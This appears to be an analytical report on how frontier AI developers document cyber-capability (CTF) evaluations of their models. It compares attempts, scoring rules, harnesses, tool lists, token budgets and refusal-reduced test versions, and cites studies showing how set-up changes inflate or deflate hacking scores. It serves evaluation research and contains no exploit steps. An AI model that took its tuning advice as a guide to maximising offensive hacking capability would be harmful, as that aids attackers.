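| Models | GPT-4o, o1 series | o3 | GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra | Claude 3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 |
| Task set and exclusions | Partly stated: 172, then "over 100" | Partly stated: "over 100" | Partly stated: exact for Astra only | Partly stated: six classes | Partly stated: 34, then 37 of 40 on Cybench, not named | Partly stated: 37, then 35 of 40 on Cybench, not named | Not found | Stated: 12 and 13 | Partly stated: benchmark names |
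| Harness | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated: Codex in two tests | Partly stated: "custom environments" | Partly stated: Incalmo, for ranges | Not found | Not found | Stated | Not found |
| Tool list | Partly stated: security software | Partly stated: Kali Linux | Partly stated: common tools | Not found | Stated: Kali Linux, Bash and others | Partly stated: Opus 4.6 only | Partly stated: Bash | Stated | Not found |
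| Internet access | Not found | Stated: no browsing | Partly stated: some Astra tests | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Stated: web search | Not found |
| Step limit and token budget | Partly stated: 30, then 60 rounds | Not found | Partly stated: tokens in some Astra tests | Not found | Partly stated: $2 per attempt on CyberGym | Not found | Not found | Partly stated: 40 steps, older models only | Not found |
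| Attempts | Stated: 10, then 12 | Stated: 16 | Partly stated: 16 on CTFs, 5 on ExploitBench | Stated: 5 | Partly stated: 30 on most CTFs | Stated: 30, then 10 on Cybench | Not found | Stated: 75 | Not found |
| Scoring rule | Stated: solved within 10 attempts, then pass@12 | Partly stated: pass@12, "best set" unexplained | Partly stated: the same on CTFs | Partly stated: pass mark, but no basis for the 30% | Stated: one success in 30, then pass@1 | Stated: pass@1 and pass@30 | Not found | Stated: one success | Not found |
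| Checkpoint | Partly stated: near-final o1 | Partly stated: in general terms | Not found | Partly stated: several versions | Partly stated: final version for Sonnet 4.5 | Partly stated: a rule with exceptions | Partly stated: product names | Stated: final version | Not found |
| Refusals removed or not | Partly stated: one version without safety training | Partly stated: helpful-only "where relevant" | Not found | Partly stated: a lower-refusal version | Partly stated: both kinds, scores not labelled | Partly stated: Opus 4.6 only | Not found | Not found | Not found |
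| Uncertainty | Not found | Partly stated: method for pass@1 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The developers report the number of attempts more consistently than any other test condition. In 2025 all three gave it for at least some of their main tests. But the same performance would get very different scores under their different scoring rules. If a model solves a challenge on 2% of its attempts, its expected score for that challenge is about 22% under OpenAI's pass@12, 45% under Anthropic's rule of one success in 30, and 78% under Google's rule of one success in 75.

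Reporting is weakest on uncertainty, where the table has a single partial entry. It is not much better on refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested model versions that refuse less, but they seldom say which version produced a given score.

Limits on steps and tokens are almost as poorly documented. OpenAI's documentation gap begins with o3, and Google's seems to affect only Gemini 3 Pro. Both models scored much higher than their predecessors, and the missing limits make those gains harder to interpret.

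Google's November 2025 report describes the harness and tools in the most detail. OpenAI was the first of the three to explain how it handled web browsing in its CTF results. Anthropic reports how many Cybench challenges it ran each time, so readers can work out how much the missing ones could change a score.

Other details disappeared besides the round limit. In 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the number of CTF challenges, and Anthropic stopped reporting its tool list, its statement on refusals and its private CTF scores. However, some of the newer tests are better documented than the ones they replaced. OpenAI gives exact task counts for Astra's exploit benchmarks and plots some of the scores against tokens. This may be partly because most of these benchmarks are public, so their makers had already written down the rules.

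### How far a missing condition can move a score

Researchers have measured the effects of several of these conditions by varying them. In *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, Merves, Conaway and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from seven providers on all 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench, a public benchmark. They extended an existing harness in which several agents divide the work, and ran a factorial study, which tests combinations of settings to separate their effects.

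Kali Linux with over 100 security tools installed raised the score by 9.5 percentage points compared with Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux. That is 19 more challenges solved in a set of 200, and a larger difference than the 7 points between the two best models, Claude Opus 4.5 (59%) and Gemini 3 Pro (52%).

Merves and colleagues found that automatically generated prompts and tips for each category of challenge often lowered scores when the model already had good tools. They also found no meaningful benefit from using models of different strengths for planning and execution. So when a developer writes that it tried various prompts and harnesses, readers can't assume that these raised the score without seeing results with and without them.

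#### One model at 31% and 93%

An older study, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), shows how much several changes together can raise a score. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks on InterCode-CTF, a high-school-level benchmark. Palisade Research, the group behind the study, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, solved 81 of 85 (95%) with OpenAI models and simple methods.

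Those two results come from different models, but Palisade's study also isolates the effect of the set-up by comparing results from the same model, GPT-4o. In the original harness, GPT-4o had one attempt of ten steps at each task and saw only the first 500 characters of each command's output. It solved 26 of the 85 tasks (31%). With a better harness, more tools, 30 turns and five attempts, it solved 79 (93%). Having o1-preview write the plan added only two more tasks, bringing the result to 95%.

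The improved harness asked the model to write down its reasoning before each command and to make a plan along the way. Palisade then changed one part of the best set-up at a time:

| Change to the best set-up | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software packages | 78 |
| Ten-second limit on each command instead of five minutes | 78 |
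| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original way of reading commands, without structured output | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o for reasoning and commands | 71 |

Switching to a smaller model reduced the number of tasks solved the most, followed closely by turning off structured output, which reduced it by eight. Structured output makes the model write its commands and flags in a fixed format, so fewer of them fail because of formatting mistakes when the harness reads them. Of the three developers, only Google describes how its harness handles badly formed commands.

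Each loss is small compared with the rise from 26 to 79, probably because the rest of a good set-up can make up for the missing part. The model was also allowed five attempts in every row. A developer that gets several of these details wrong could lose far more than the sum of the losses in the table.

Contamination may account for some of the 95%. When Turtayev and colleagues asked the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right. Seven of them took only one or two turns, which suggested to the researchers that those tasks were straightforward. Without all nine, the best set-up would still have solved at least 72 of the remaining 76 tasks, or 95%. But this check can't rule out that the models had seen parts of other solutions, and the researchers suspected that some of the benchmark was in the training data.

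They also had trouble keeping the sets of tasks comparable. Palisade excluded 15 of the 100 tasks, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. Palisade says DeepMind excluded the same 15 and seven more, which would leave 78 tasks, but DeepMind reported 81.

The harness may matter less for newer models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses a software engineering benchmark to compare the best models in a minimal harness with the best agents built by outside developers. In late 2024 the outside developers' harnesses raised average success by almost 40%, but more recent tests showed signs that the gap was narrowing. AISI was unsure whether harnesses had become less important or the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference. Palisade's 62-point gain dates from the same period as the largest gap, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a 2026 model.

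#### The growing effect of the token budget

The token budget seems to matter more for newer models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed UK AISI's tests of ten models on 71 CTF tasks. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at that limit.

The researchers counted a model as "still improving" if its score was rising by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. This is a low bar, since a model at exactly that rate would gain only 0.3 points from a doubled token budget. Even so, the result means none of the ten scores was clearly a maximum. Some other fields are different. On a software engineering benchmark, for example, nearly doubling the usual maximum of 16 million tokens added only about 0.3 points.

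UK AISI has also estimated how the token budget affects the length of tasks a model can complete with 80% probability, measured by the time a skilled human would need. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made progress across the past year's models look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper.

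A developer that keeps the same small budget from one model to the next may therefore understate how quickly its models are improving. If it raises the budget without saying so, it will overstate the improvement.

In UK AISI's tests, a model's success rate rises by about the same number of points each time its token budget doubles. UK AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so a developer that gave this model four times as many tokens as a competitor did would get a score about 11 points higher.

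#### A condition missing from the ten

A reader should also know how many answers the model may submit and what it learns from a wrong one, which the ten conditions leave out. McFadyen and colleagues report that the harness in the UK AISI tests told the models whether they had completed a cyber task. The harness that came with Cybench ends the attempt when the model submits an answer. OpenAI doesn't say in its CTF passage for o3 which of these applied.

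On the five benchmarks the researchers studied, the gain from repeated answers ranged from about 6 points in mathematics to 17 on a set of expert questions. It was about 10 points on command-line tasks, which resemble CTFs most closely. The researchers did not measure the effect on CTFs, where it may be smaller because a flag is a long string that a model can rarely guess.

Their way of discounting lucky successes is also worth copying. They counted a model as able to do a task only if it succeeded in at least two of five attempts. A model with a 10% success rate on a task has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice. A developer that already records every attempt could report how many tasks its model solved at least once and how many it solved at least twice.

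### Comparing two scores from November 2025

In November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published CTF scores. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%, probably on OpenAI's professional challenges, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% on Cybench, whose challenges are also at professional level. Because the scores appear to come from different sets of challenges, the higher one may not mean that Anthropic's model was better at hacking.

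The scoring rules favour OpenAI's model, because Anthropic's 82% is pass@1, while OpenAI normally reports pass@12 for its CTFs. If OpenAI's 76% is a pass@12 score, its model's pass@1 could be between about 6% (a twelfth of 76%) and 76%. Opus 4.5's pass@12 would be at least 82%. Using the same metric for both models would keep Opus 4.5's lead the same or widen it.

The order of the two models' scores could reverse if both were tested on the same challenges. When OpenAI replaced its CTF set in 2025, it said models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new one, although it described both sets as curated public challenges at the same three levels. If Cybench were easier than OpenAI's new set by the same proportion, Opus 4.5's 82% would correspond to 41–57% on OpenAI's challenges. There is no evidence that Cybench is that much easier, but nothing in the two cards rules it out.

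"Professional level" is too broad a label to settle this, because two sets of professional challenges can differ enormously in difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues introduced Cybench in 2024, the models they tested could solve a task without help only if human teams had solved it in 11 minutes or less. The hardest task had taken human teams more than a day.

Neither developer states its token budget for these tests, and a difference in budget could also outweigh the gap between the models. In UK AISI's example, a fourfold difference in budget would change the score by almost twice the six points between the two scores. The operating system is less of a concern, because Kali Linux is the standard environment for Cybench and OpenAI's machine also comes with security tools.

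Google's results show how easily such a comparison can mislead. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of Google's 12 hard challenges, or 92%, which looks better than Opus 4.5's 82%. But when Merves and colleagues ran both models on the same 200 challenges, Opus 4.5 scored 59% and Gemini 3 Pro 52%. That ranking isn't final either, since they note that scores also reflect how well a model works with the harness and the provider's interface.

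A valid comparison between the OpenAI and Anthropic models would need:

- the same challenges, with a list of any that either developer leaves out
- pass@1 and pass@12, calculated from the same attempts
- scores at several token budgets, up to the same maximum
- the same rules on web access, repeated answers and flags obtained by an unintended route
- one set of results in a common harness and another in each developer's own

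Both developers could do this on Cybench without revealing private tasks. UK AISI's average cost was about $10 for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that rate, 12 attempts at all 40 challenges would cost roughly $4,800 per model and harness. That is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models, though staff time would add to it.

However, Cybench is too small to confirm a six-point lead, which amounts to two or three of its 40 challenges. If each model faced its own random sample of challenges, a tester would need about 700 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 76% and 82%. The tester would need fewer if both models faced the same challenges, because the tester could look at the ones that only one model solved. The developers would have to publish results for each challenge to make this possible.

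Even with 200 challenges, the seven-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro has a margin of error of about ten points if one treats their results as separate samples. Comparing the two models challenge by challenge might give a more precise estimate of the gap.

### Corrections after publication

Developers sometimes change a system card after releasing it, so two readers may cite different versions of the same card. The online copy of the o3 and o4-mini card is dated 1 March 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released the models. A reader who relied on that date would place o3 before GPT-4o and conclude that OpenAI's score on professional CTFs fell from 59% with o3 to 1% with GPT-4o within a few months.

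OpenAI also added a section to this card on 24 April 2026, a year after the release, about how well a monitor can detect problems by reading the models' written reasoning. OpenAI dates the addition at the top of the section, which is good practice. But it also says there that it is assessing GPT-5.2 Thinking, although the results are mostly about o3. That sentence probably comes from another card, like the old challenge counts in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5.

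The Astra card has a change log at the top. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI had listed changes on three dates, the first of them six days after publication. In one entry, OpenAI says it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration. In another, it says it removed a chart to reduce confusion. No entry mentions a change to the cyber tests of Astra itself. The log identifies the sections that changed but doesn't give the old health scores, so a reader needs an earlier copy of the card to see how much they changed.

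Anthropic also uses change logs, and the one in the Opus 4.6 card records even very small corrections. Google puts the date of the latest update on its Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Readers can tell from the date which version they have, but they have to compare versions to find out what changed.

Change logs miss the most important revisions to cyber scores, because developers tend to make these in the card for a later model. All three have done so:

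| Model | Original result | Later result | Where the developer explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0% on college CTFs | 25% | One sentence in the o1 card, without details |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% on Cybench | About 100% | A chart caption in the Mythos Preview card |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower scores on the older CTF suite | Much better scores | The Gemini 2.5 Pro card, with both results in one chart |

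Google's approach is the most useful of these because readers can see the old and new results together.

OpenAI's comparison scores can also change without any correction. OpenAI warns in the o3 card that figures for older models still in use come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch, and it gives a similar warning in the Astra card. An older model's bar in a new chart may therefore describe a different version from the one in that model's own card. Comparing against the latest version is reasonable for someone choosing between products, but a reader measuring progress since an earlier release needs the version and test date of each bar.

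Someone who looks up Opus 4.6 will usually open its card, where the log up to 6 March has no entry for Cybench. Anthropic could add an entry there with the corrected score and a link to the later card. OpenAI could do the same for o1-preview, and would also need to say what it changed in the test.
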